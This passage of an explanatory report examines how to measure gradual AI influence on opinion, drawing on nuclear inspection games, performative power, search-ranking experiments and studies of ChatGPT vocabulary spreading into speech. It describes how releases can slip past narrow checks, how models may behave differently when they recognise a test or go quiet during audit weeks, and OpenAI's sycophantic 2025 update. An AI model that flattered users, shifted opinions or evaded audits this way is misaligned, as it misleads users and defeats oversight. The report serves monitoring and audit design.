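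If a new assistant also pushed users by 0.1 points a week, the analyst would then find no influence, because the predicted drift would already be 0.1. If a later version pushed by 0.15, she would find only 0.05, and after she retrained the model on that version's users she might find nothing. Retraining would thus reset the reference for the whole population, just as comparing each user with her own recent past resets it for that user.

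### Population norms and common trends

Analysts often judge a person against what is currently normal. A company might flag the 1% of users whose opinions have changed most. If all users move 26 points in the same direction, their ranking stays the same and the company flags no more people than before. Rose made a similar complaint about medicine, where laboratories define a normal result by what is common in the local population. By that standard, high blood pressure can count as normal in a city where most people have it.

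Statistical adjustment for common trends has the same effect. A frequently used model describes person i's opinion in week t as

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + β·Dᵢₜ + error,

where aᵢ is her usual opinion, bₜ is the movement common to everyone that week, Dᵢₜ is her use of the assistant and β is the effect of that use. If everyone uses the assistant equally in a given week, Dᵢₜ is the same for all of them. The model then has no way to separate the assistant's effect from bₜ.

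The analyst can estimate β from variation in use, but not the part of the effect that reaches users and non-users alike. In the small model of social influence, that part is the same for everyone in a given week, so bₜ absorbs it and she reports only the direct effect, 1 point out of 5.

If the analyst dropped the adjustment, she would wrongly attribute the effects of other events to the assistant, since an election or a rise in fuel prices also shifts everyone's views at once. A randomised control group removes the effects of both these events and the assistant's shared influence, because both groups experience them equally. If support for the carbon tax rises by 4 points in a year among both users and non-users, she needs a population or period with less exposure to the assistant to find out how much of the rise the assistant caused.

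## Influence that adapts to a known test

Suppose the company behind the carbon-tax assistant compares every new release with the previous one and blocks any that shifts users' opinions by 0.25 points or more. It makes 50 releases a year, and each shifts opinions by 0.2 points in the same direction. Every release passes, and by the end of the year opinions have shifted by 10 points. As with the hundred launches described earlier, a fixed reference would prevent this. If the company compared each release with the version from 1 January, the second would already fail, with a shift of 0.4 points.

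This can happen without anyone intending it, but only if something makes releases tend to push in the same direction. If each release were equally likely to push either way, the total after 50 releases would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Selection for versions that bring users back, as described earlier, could create that tendency.

Regulators of medical software face a similar problem, because developers can update software quickly and easily. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies "bio-creep", in which a series of individually approved updates gradually makes a product worse. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules with no guaranteed limit on wrong approvals. Rules with a guaranteed limit controlled bio-creep and blocked few beneficial updates.

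### Selection against a check

A check also affects which kinds of influence survive. Suppose two candidate versions bring people back equally often. One shifts opinions on the carbon tax by 0.4 points, and the other shifts opinions on immigration by the same amount. Without a check, the company is equally likely to release either. If it checks only opinions on the tax, it always releases the version that shifts opinions on immigration. Measured influence falls to zero, but users' opinions move as much as before. A penalty during training can have the same effect, because it makes one kind of influence less rewarding without changing the reward for the others.

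A candidate can also pass because of measurement error. Suppose a developer has ten candidates that each push opinion by 0.2 points, and its measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1. If it releases the candidate with the lowest result, that result will average about 0.05, although the true push is still 0.2. Retesting the same candidate has a similar effect. A candidate with a true push of 0.3 has a 31% chance of measuring below the 0.25 limit in a single test, but a 77% chance of doing so at least once in four tests.

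A release process can miss a problem even when no one is trying to beat it, as happened with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the model overly supportive and insincere. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused this in combination. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also looked at those ratings, among other measures, when it tested the update on a small number of users before release. A model that had learned to please the people rating it could therefore do well in both training and testing.

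The newsletter Interconnects points out that OpenAI's expert testers sensed something was wrong while the other scores looked strong. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that such informal testing is meant to catch what automated evaluations and user tests might miss. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The problem was with one release, so it is not evidence of influence building up slowly, and none of these accounts measures whether users' opinions changed.

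### Nuclear material accounting

An opponent who knows the test and plans around it is harder to catch. Researchers have studied this problem using inspection games, which *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2018) defines as mathematical models of an inspectorate verifying that an operator keeps to agreed rules. The operator may gain by breaking the rules, and the inspectorate usually has too few resources to check everything.

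One application is to nuclear plants, where inspectors need to know whether someone has removed material such as plutonium. They use a material balance, which Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, write in effect as

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + net inflow − closing inventory.

Matter does not disappear, so the result should be zero if nobody has removed anything and every measurement is exact. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives a net 20 kg and ends with 117 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. That gap would be suspicious if the balance's measurement error had a standard deviation of 1 kg, but unremarkable if it were 4 kg. The inspector chooses a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare.

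The operator can also choose when to divert if there are several periods. In Avenhaus and Zamir's basic model, he decides at the start whether to divert a fixed total, M, and how to divide it between the periods. The inspector sees all the balances before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

Avenhaus and Zamir solve this in two parts. The first part fixes the false-alarm rate, then has the inspector choose a test to maximise the chance of detection and the operator choose a schedule to minimise it. The second part determines the false-alarm rate and how often the operator breaks the rules, which depend on what each side gains or loses from each outcome. The first part doesn't depend on these gains and losses, so an inspector can find the best test for a given false-alarm rate without knowing how much the operator wants the material.

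### Why the running total gives the best guarantee

The solution to the first part is to add up all the balances and compare the running total with a single threshold. Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, proves this for jointly normal measurement errors with known variances and correlations. With independent errors, the argument has two steps.

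1. Any schedule that removes M kilograms raises the expected total by M. The operator therefore cannot reduce the chance of detection by changing the timing.
2. If the inspector knew the schedule, the best test would weight each balance by the loss in that period divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the operator makes each loss proportional to that variance. The weights are then all equal, and the best test is the plain sum. No other test can do better against this schedule, so none can guarantee more than the running total does.

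Every inventory except the first and last also cancels out of the sum, because it is the closing inventory of one period and the opening inventory of the next.

Suppose twelve monthly balances have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Their total has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5 kg. A test of the running total with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 8.6 kg. If the inspector instead tested each month separately, she would keep the same yearly false-alarm rate by raising an alarm whenever a month's balance exceeded 2.63 kg.

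| Timing of the 8.6 kg loss | Running total | Separate monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Equally over three months | 80% | 94% |
| Equally over twelve months | 80% | 29% |

The monthly tests are better against the first two schedules. But an operator who knew about the tests would choose the third schedule, so monthly testing guarantees only 29%. An inspector with good reason to expect a sudden loss might still prefer the monthly tests.

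### The conflict with early warning

The running total gives its guarantee only at the end of the year, even if the loss happened in January, and that may be too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models cases with a "critical time", the longest delay before detection that still meets the purpose of the agreement. If the worry were the carbon-tax assistant's effect on a vote in March, a result in December would not help.

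The inspector could check the running total after every period, but she would have to raise the thresholds to keep false alarms equally rare. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) calculates how much the higher thresholds reduce detection in a model plant with 60 balance periods of five working days each. It also considers tests that subtract from each balance the part that earlier balances predict. The table gives the chance of detection, with a total false-alarm rate of 5%.

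| Loss | Best test if the schedule were known | Running total checked every period | Adjusted balances tested separately | Cumulative-sum test on adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg, spread almost evenly | 94.5% | 90.3% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| 50 kg, spread almost evenly | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 50 kg, in two bursts of six periods | over 99% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Checking every period reduced the chance of detecting the even loss of 500 kg by only about four percentage points, so a test can give early warning with little reduction in detection. But the running total was very poor at finding the bursts, because the model plant's instruments had constant errors that added up over time. With those errors, the total had a standard deviation of 154 kg. It would have been about 21 kg if the plant had recalibrated its instruments after every period and the constant errors in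 the inventory measurements were negligible.

A steady loss looks like a constant instrument error, so tests on the adjusted balances detect it badly. They detect bursts well, because a burst stands out against the periods around it. Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that no single test is best for every pattern, and suggest combining a test suited to bursts with one suited to steady losses.

If the inspector in the twelve-month example combined the tests this way, allowing a 2.5% false-alarm rate for the running total and 2.5% for the monthly tests, the guaranteed chance of detecting a loss of 8.6 kg would fall modestly, from 80% to about 70%. However, a loss of 8.6 kg in one month would almost certainly trigger an alarm that month.

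An opponent can also adapt to the early check. Avenhaus and Zamir calculated this for a two-period game in which an early loss harms the inspector more the longer it goes undetected. In one set of results, raising the weight of this harm from 0.05 to 0.6 led the inspector to lower the first-period alarm threshold. The share of the diversion that the operator planned for the first period fell from about 50% to 30%. False alarms rose from 15% to 20%, while the chance of missing a diversion fell only from 46% to 44%.

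Inspectors therefore have to choose their aim. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 statement that, in the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), timeliness is never as important as detection sensitivity. *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses* (1988) considers a different aim, minimising the largest expected amount that an operator could divert.

### Opinions have no ledger

The argument for the running total applies only partly to influence. The plant's opening inventory and recorded flows determine how much plutonium should be there, and that amount doesn't change if some goes missing. Nothing comparable determines what a user would now think about the carbon tax without the assistant's influence. A control group can provide an estimate, but if the assistant's influence reaches that group too, the estimate shifts along with the opinions being measured.

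Survey error stays the same size however long a test lasts, because the errors in any surveys between the first and the last cancel out. Natural drift does not cancel in this way, because it consists of real changes in opinion.

Errors in a plant's measured flows also add up, but engineers can estimate them by measuring the same batch again, whereas nobody can repeat a user's year to see how she would have drifted. Estimating errors is difficult even in a plant. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, found that a test on adjusted balances tolerated modest mistakes in the estimated errors across many idealised plants considered together, but not necessarily at any particular plant.

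A steady national trend is the closest parallel to a constant instrument error. A control group corrects for the trend, as recalibration corrects for the error, as long as the influence has not reached the group.

The two problems also differ in what counts as a violation. In the basic model, the operator wants a fixed amount of material and has no use for less. Influence on opinion has no natural minimum, so someone has to decide how large a total would matter. Opposite pushes on opinion can also cancel each other, while diverted amounts cannot, because they are never negative.

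The running total is therefore a good choice for detecting influence that may be slow and consistently in one direction, but the mathematical guarantee depends on conditions that opinion data may not meet. The guarantee is also for the worst case, in which a company schedules its influence to be as hard to detect as possible. If a company has never tried to hide its influence, another test may find it sooner.

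### Unannounced checks

A company could make its check harder to adapt to by keeping the dates unpredictable. Suppose the company makes releases in 50 weeks, and an auditor can examine the assistant's answers closely in 5 of them. If everyone knows the dates, the answers could be balanced in those weeks and slanted in the other 45. If the auditor chooses the weeks at random without announcing them, influence that is active in any 10 weeks has a 69% chance of overlapping with at least one audit.

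Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) analyse unannounced inspections at nuclear facilities in the European Union. These inspections had attracted major attention from the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) models "silent" inspections, which the operator does not notice unless the inspector raises a false alarm. AI developers and outside researchers have reported that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a silent check of an assistant might sample ordinary conversations instead of sending it recognisable test questions.

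Even an unannounced audit in the right week can miss a small effect, because a one-week comparison of opinions needs just as many users whether or not it is announced. Unannounced checks work best for content that an auditor can recognise immediately, such as a slanted answer. To find a slow shift in opinion, the auditor still has to measure the total change.

Measuring the total influence also helps catch a system that behaves well only during checks. If the assistant stops influencing users in the week of the survey, the opinions it has already changed do not immediately change back, so a comparison with an uninfluenced holdout would still reveal the changes. This advantage shrinks if the influence fades quickly. Surprise surveys then help again, because a system that can't predict the survey date can't reliably stop early enough for its effects to fade.

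### Measures kept out of training

A developer can also withhold a measure from training, so that the system gets no reward for scoring well on it. In the example of the two candidates, a withheld set of questions about immigration would have revealed the shift that the carbon-tax check missed. The questions don't have to cover every topic if developers and systems can't predict which ones will appear.

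Even if a developer withholds a test from training, it still selects for releases that pass the test if it rejects every release that fails and keeps trying. Some of the releases it selects will pass by chance. The test becomes less informative each time the developer uses it to choose between versions. One remedy is to test the chosen version again with new users and new questions, and to accept that result even if the developer dislikes it.

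But new questions complicate the running total. If the evaluator replaces her whole survey every few months, she cannot tell whether a change in the answers reflects a change in people or in the questions. She could keep a small core of questions secret and unchanged for years, and rotate the rest. The core would measure slow change, and the rotating questions would test for influence on topics that earlier tests left out. This requires a larger survey, and people who answer the core questions may eventually disclose them.

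### Outside evaluators and secrecy

In their 1985 calculations, Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the plant operator has not falsified the data, but they note that under general safeguards somebody has to verify this. A company that tests its own assistant asks the public to make the same assumption. The company chooses the control group, collects the answers and decides which results to publish.

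An outside evaluator could hold the secret questions, choose the dates and calculate the total from the original records. She would need to confirm that the company assigned the holdout group at random and kept its members from using the assistant. She would also need access to individual users' data, which creates a privacy risk, and enough independence that the company could not replace her after an unwelcome result.

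Keeping a test secret makes it harder to adapt to, but also harder for others to verify. Suppose the evaluator publishes neither the questions nor the data. If she reports that opinions moved by 3 points, the company cannot show that the questions were biased. If she reports no influence, the public cannot tell whether the test could have detected any.

The evaluator can publish a test's false-alarm rate, the size of influence it can detect and the rule for choosing audit dates without making the test easier to evade, as long as she keeps the dates and questions secret. Before the test, she can also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When she retires the questions, she can release them so that others can check that they match the code. A match would prove that she had not changed the questions after seeing the answers, but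 not that the questions were good.

Announcing the rule can also deter violations. Avenhaus and Zamir report that if an inspector commits to a test in advance and announces it, the operator obeys the rules in equilibrium, and a slightly stricter test makes obeying strictly better for him. Suppose a company gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one. Ignoring losses from false alarms, the company expects to lose by violating once the chance of detection exceeds 1 in 5. An imperfect test can therefore deter violations if the penalty is large enough.

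Deterrence only works on someone who anticipates the penalty. It might lead a company to change how it develops the assistant, but it does not directly affect a selection process that favours whichever releases pass the test.

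## Measuring influence on a whole population

To measure how the carbon-tax assistant has affected opinion, an outside evaluator would ideally compare its users with people it has never reached. There may be no such people if nearly everyone uses an assistant or reads text written with one. She can still compare different versions of the assistant, places that got it at different times, or the present with records from before it existed. Each comparison relies on its own assumption, and most measure something narrower than the total effect.

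### Performative power

One option is to ask how much people would change if the company changed its system, which doesn't require anyone to be unexposed. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's performative power as

P = max over f in F of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The terms mean the following:

- u is one of the N people under study.
- z(u) is what the analyst measures about that person under the company's current system, such as her opinion on the carbon tax.
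- f is another action the company could take, and F is the set of all such actions the analyst considers.
- z_f(u) is what she would measure about the same person if the company took action f.
- dist is the distance between the two measurements, and E averages it over chance.
- The maximum (strictly, a supremum) picks out the action that would change people most on average.

Suppose an assistant has four users and the company could introduce either of two slants.

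| User | Opinion now | With the same slant for everyone | With a personalised slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 34 | 26 |
| Ben | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| Chloe | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| Dev | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Average distance from now | – | 2 | 3 |

If these are the company's only options, its performative power is 3. The personalised slant leaves the average opinion at 50, but it counts as the stronger action because the definition adds up distances regardless of direction.

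Performative power measures what a company could do from now on. An assistant that has already moved a country by 26 points may have little room to move it further, so P could be small despite the large past effect. The definition also covers only one company at a time. If ten assistants share a slant, a user who leaves one gets the same slant from the next, so each company could have little power alone while the ten together shift opinion a great deal. Hardt and colleagues add that a finding of power does not establish harm without further argument.

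The definition is useful in practice because P is a maximum, so the effect of any action the company could take is a lower bound on P. An analyst doesn't have to find the most influential action. A randomised comparison also gives a lower bound, because the difference between two group averages is never larger than the average distance between individuals.

A low P would also be reassuring about incentives. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that a company can predict its users well either by learning what they are like or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering, provided its prediction error changes smoothly with the data.

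### Lower bounds from display slots

A platform's ranking system typically gives each item a score on a continuous scale, but the page has a fixed number of slots. Two advertisements with almost identical scores can therefore end up in first and second place. Researchers can compare how many clicks each one gets. If the two are otherwise alike, the difference in clicks is due to position.

Hardt and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on performative power. The platform could swap the top two items for every viewer by changing its scores slightly, so this swap is one of the actions in F. If each viewer responds only to her own page, swapping the items for one viewer at a time has the same average effect as swapping them for everyone. Performative power is then at least as large as the effect of position.

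They apply this to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which used such breaks to compare the first and second slots. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, an increase of about 21% on the second slot's usual rate of about 0.0233.

The second step assumes no interference. In the small model of social influence, where the direct effect is 1 point and the total effect is 5, the method would give 1, which is still a valid lower bound. But in the version where people react against their friends' changes, the total effect is only 0.67, so 1 would be too high to be a lower bound.

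### An experiment on Google results

Outsiders can also run the experiment. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. The question had come up in an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

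The researchers wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 people installed. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement of the results at random and then displayed them. Over five months, this produced 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

Swapping the first two Google results cut the share of searches in which people clicked the original top result from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third cut that share by 27 percentage points. By this measure, Google's performative power over clicks on its top result is at least 0.27 per search. In the small set of searches that normally displayed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and putting advertisements or boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

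Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that each ranking therefore nearly confirmed itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A company using such a model would see no sign in its data that users might have behaved differently under another model. A good fit between a system and its users is therefore weak evidence that the system did not influence them.

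The experiment shows that independent researchers can measure a platform's power without its cooperation. But its 85 participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, and it measured only clicks. The analysis also assumes that rearranging a page doesn't affect what the same person does in later searches. This assumption is reasonable for small, unnoticed changes and lets each person serve in every group, but it rules out any influence that builds up from one search to the next.

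### Places, bans and old records

To measure influence that has already happened, researchers need variation in exposure that they didn't create. They have four common ways to use it.

| Method | Comparison | Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction | Change in a region with the assistant, minus the change in a region still waiting for it | The two regions would otherwise have moved in parallel | The company launches first where opinion is already changing, or influence crosses the border |
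| Bans and outages | Change where the assistant is unavailable, minus the change where it still works | Nothing else happens at the same time, and people really stop using it | People switch to another assistant or get around the ban |
| Records from before exposure | Opinion now, minus a projection of the earlier trend | The trend would have continued | An election or a change in fuel prices shifts the trend |
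| Synthetic control | The exposed region, minus a weighted mix of other regions that matched its earlier path | The mix would have kept matching, and its regions are unexposed | Influence reaches those regions too, or no mix matches well |

With a staggered introduction, comparing regions works only while one of them still doesn't have the assistant. Suppose the assistant raises support for the tax by 1 point a month wherever it is available, and it reaches the north in January and the south in July. From January to June, support rises by 6 points in the north and doesn't change in the south, so the comparison correctly shows a 6-point effect. From July to December, support rises by 6 points in both regions, so an analyst who uses the north as the control group for the southern launch finds no effect.

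Bans have a different weakness, which is that they show how quickly influence fades or stops growing but reveal little about how much has accumulated. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. Suppose a country blocked the carbon-tax assistant for that long after five years of use. If nothing fades, the ban prevents four weekly pushes of 0.1 points, so opinion ends up 0.4 points below its level in a similar country without a ban. If 60% of any shift fades in a month, the accumulated shift falls from about 0.5 points to 0.2, a difference of 0.3. These results differ by only about 0.1 points, although the total influence is 26 points in the first case and half a point in the second. An outage of a few hours would reveal even less.

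Old records avoid the problem of finding unexposed people, because everyone was unexposed before the system existed. They also help when content has shifted, because an auditor could compare today's feed with articles from before 2022 as well as with the current baseline. But she would have to separate the assistant's influence from everything else that has happened since. Nobody can create these records afterwards, so a survey that didn't cover the carbon tax before the assistant arrived can't supply them.

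A synthetic control improves on a simple projection by using data from comparison regions over the same years. The analyst chooses nonnegative weights that sum to 1 so that the weighted average of these regions tracks the exposed region before the launch. The gap between the two after the launch is the estimated effect. The analyst then repeats the calculation, treating each comparison region in turn as the exposed one. If many of these placebo tests produce gaps as large as the original, chance could explain the result.

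### Following averages without a network

If a company can still randomise a new feature, it may be able to estimate the total effect without knowing who influences whom. The method is called causal message passing, and Shirani and Bayati introduced it in 2024. It follows the average outcomes of groups over time and estimates how each group's average depends on its own treatment and on what the whole population did previously. In simplified form,

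group average now = δ + τ × share of group treated + a × share of population treated + b × population average last time.

Here δ is the starting level, τ is the direct effect, and a and b measure spillover. The full version also lets treatment change the strength of the spillover.

For example, if the company treats a random half of the people in the small model of social influence, which has a spillover factor of 0.8, the averages are as follows.

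| Round | Treated half | Untreated half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.22 |

A per-user test would show an effect of 1 in every round. The table also shows the spillover, because in each round the untreated half moves by 0.8 times the previous average for everyone. With τ = 1 and b = 0.8, the analyst can calculate the total effect of treating everyone, even though spillover has reached the whole control group. The shift would be 1 point in the first round, then 1.8, then 2.44, rising toward 5.

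The calculation works only if the fitted rule still holds when the treated share rises from half the population to all of it. If the effect changes abruptly at some share above one half, the projection will miss that change. A news event that affects everyone during the experiment can also look like spillover, although varying the treated share over time helps to tell the two apart. The proof assumes a large population in which each person's influence on another is very small, with its strength drawn independently from a bell curve. Populations with tight groups of friends or a few hugely popular accounts may not meet these assumptions.

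Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, extend the method to platforms where some accounts are AI agents and nobody knows which. They assume the analyst has a probability that each account is human, for example from a classifier. The analyst forms groups that differ both in their members' average probability of being human and in how long those members were treated, fits the rule to all the groups, and then calculates the effect for an all-human group.

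Overman and colleagues' estimates were accurate on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the AI agents. They also cite a comparison, using real experiments, of the original method, which doesn't use information about the network, with methods that do. Their extension has been tested only in the simulation. Like any experiment, it measures the effect of a new feature from the start of the test, so it can't measure how an assistant affected people in the years before.

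### Words people picked up from ChatGPT

The clearest measured case of a possible population-wide effect of AI is in language. Researchers can look for a change because ChatGPT has an exact release date, it overuses certain words, and there are archives of earlier speech and writing.

Writing has changed a lot, according to figures collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). One analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed implies that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of those from 2024. Such estimates rely on excess vocabulary. If the share of abstracts containing a word is 10 percentage points higher than its earlier trend predicts, and only AI use explains the excess, then AI affected at least 10% of abstracts. A study of 1.1 million papers estimated that the share of AI-modified content had reached 22% in computer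 science and 9% in mathematics by September 2024.

These figures measure how often people let a model change their text. Someone can paste in an edited abstract and go on speaking as before, so changes in speech are better evidence that people themselves have changed.

In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours in total.

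1. They asked ChatGPT to edit human-written texts and compared word frequencies before and after. Words it added unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", received high scores.
2. For each high-scoring word, they built a synthetic control from words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. The weighted mix matched how the high-scoring word had been spreading before ChatGPT's release.
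3. They compared the word with its control after 30 November 2022, the date of the release.

In the academic talks, "delve" rose significantly above its control (p = 0.010), and the gap was larger with ChatGPT's true release date than with the other dates tested. Use of many of the 20 words ChatGPT favours most had risen by about 25% to 50% a year after the release. Others showed no significant change, and none fell significantly.

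The comparison uses words that ChatGPT doesn't favour as its control group, so it doesn't need people who were unexposed to ChatGPT. Its main assumption is that each mix of these words shows how the favoured word would have spread without ChatGPT.

### Rival explanations for the new vocabulary

The simplest alternative explanation is that speakers were reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Yakura and colleagues therefore examined podcasts with dialogue, which are more spontaneous. Use of "delve" rose significantly above its control in three of the five topics they tested, with a p-value of 0.03 for science and technology and 0.04 for both business and education. Podcasts about religion and sport showed no significant rise (p-values of 0.29 and 0.66).

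This pattern fits the idea that people with more exposure to ChatGPT changed more, but the podcast evidence is weaker than the evidence from talks. A standard correction for testing five topics would require a p-value below 0.01, and none of the topics meets that threshold. A significant result for business and a non-significant one for sport also don't prove that the two topics differ.

The mix of speakers may have changed as well. If more academics started podcasts after 2022, formal words would have become more common without anyone changing how they talk. The synthetic controls correct for this only if the ordinary words in them are equally typical of academics. Some speakers, probably most often on technology podcasts, may also have said "delve" because they were discussing ChatGPT's word choices. Repeating the analysis without episodes that mention AI would help check for this.

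Two other studies had similar findings. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) compares about 11 million words of unscripted podcasts from before 2022 with 11 million from afterwards. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that this comparison found the same convergence. The podcast study deliberately used popular science and technology podcasts, whose speakers were likely to have encountered AI-generated language, so it has no less exposed group for comparison. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences and found more frequent use of words such as "significant" in both abstracts and talks.

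Together, the studies make it likely that ChatGPT changed how some groups speak, but they don't show whether speakers learned the words from the model, from AI-edited papers or from one another. An estimate of the total effect doesn't need to separate these routes, since all three count. However, a per-user test would miss any word that had spread to users and non-users alike. Yakura and colleagues suggest that the words may already have reached people who never used the model, but their data don't identify those people.

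A preference for "delve" differs greatly from a political opinion, but researchers could apply the same design to opinions using a survey with many questions. They would score how strongly popular assistants favor one answer to each question, then check whether public opinion moved further after 2022 on the questions where the assistants' preferences are strongest. The comparison would fail if the assistants had picked up those preferences from trends already under way, as they might if they learned from recent text.

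### Cohorts with measured exposure

Population-wide effects would be easier to measure if researchers had been recording people's exposure to AI from the start. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose recording this exposure to study effects on health, using methods borrowed from research on air pollution. They compare current experiments, which typically give people one task and measure the outcome soon afterwards, to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

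The proposal separates personal exposure to AI from ambient exposure. Personal exposure is someone's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for advice. Ambient exposure comes from a person's surroundings, such as a feed that an algorithm has ranked or a doctor who uses an AI tool.

Parikh and colleagues would measure personal exposure by recording people's access to AI tools, which ones they use, how often, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. They would measure ambient exposure by recording regulation, platforms' rules and the properties of the models, including how often companies update them. Researchers would follow the same people for years, check their reported use against phone records, and treat new laws or changes to safety filters as natural experiments.

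One proposed study would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression, measure their chatbot use over 12 months, and then count new cases. The main difficulty, which the proposal acknowledges, is that adolescents prone to depression may be more likely to seek out chatbots.

The paper's example of the approach is a survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high-school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Parikh and colleagues report that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes.

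They say that existing health and digital surveys could add questions about AI at "modest incremental cost", but give no budget for new cohorts, which would cost more because they involve tracking phones and staying in touch with participants. In studies of opinion, sample size need not be the main expense. Suppose a survey asks 1,163 people about the carbon tax at the start and end of a year, with the natural drift and survey error used earlier. If the same people answer both times, a test for a shift in either direction at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a national shift of about 1.3 points. If new people answer each time and opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the shift has to be about 3.5 points for the same chance of detection. Either survey would easily detect the 5.2 points that the assistant adds in a year.

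Attributing the shift to the assistant is harder. A cohort study compares people with more and less exposure, so it can miss ambient influence that reaches everybody, for the reason Rose gave. Epidemiologists can study air pollution by comparing cities, because its level differs between them. Parikh and colleagues note that ambient AI exposure isn't tied to places like this, because one model update can change it for millions of people everywhere. But updates have exact dates, so a cohort study that surveys people every month could look for a change in trend after each one.

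### Who can obtain the data

Most researchers can access speech archives and public posts, and survey organisations can measure opinions. But AI companies hold the data on which version of a system each person used, when they used it, and what responses they got. Parikh and colleagues say that studying AI's effects from this data alone is like studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes, because it leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product. They want governments to require AI companies to share data, as they require pharmaceutical companies to do.

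In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires this of some companies. The full act has applied since 17 February 2024. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties once the Commission has designated them:

- Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
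- Under Article 35, they must take reasonable measures against the risks they find.
- Under Article 37, they must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.
- Under Article 40, they must give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU.

To use Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. Since 29 October 2025, Commission rules have governed access to data that isn't public. She could ask for records of who saw an AI feature and when, which would make many of the comparisons above possible. But the article only gives access to data, so she can't use it to make a platform set up a holdout. Its duties apply to platforms and search engines, so an assistant that is neither may not be covered.

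Researchers may not get the data access they are promised on paper. According to a report cited by Tsirtsis and colleagues, all platforms withdrew from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' data access. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

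### Gradual influence in EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law would probably not stop the influence they studied, in which AI slightly changes the slant of people's posts. They describe the EU's AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

| Provision | Applies from | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 | A mild slant may not meet either condition |
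| Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to document their testing | 2 August 2025 | It doesn't clearly require them to test for slant |
| Article 55 requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 | A slant may not count as a systemic risk |
| Article 50 requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
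| Annex III treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk | 2 December 2027 | A slant that nobody intended isn't covered |

The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those makers' duties began. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 set the date for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

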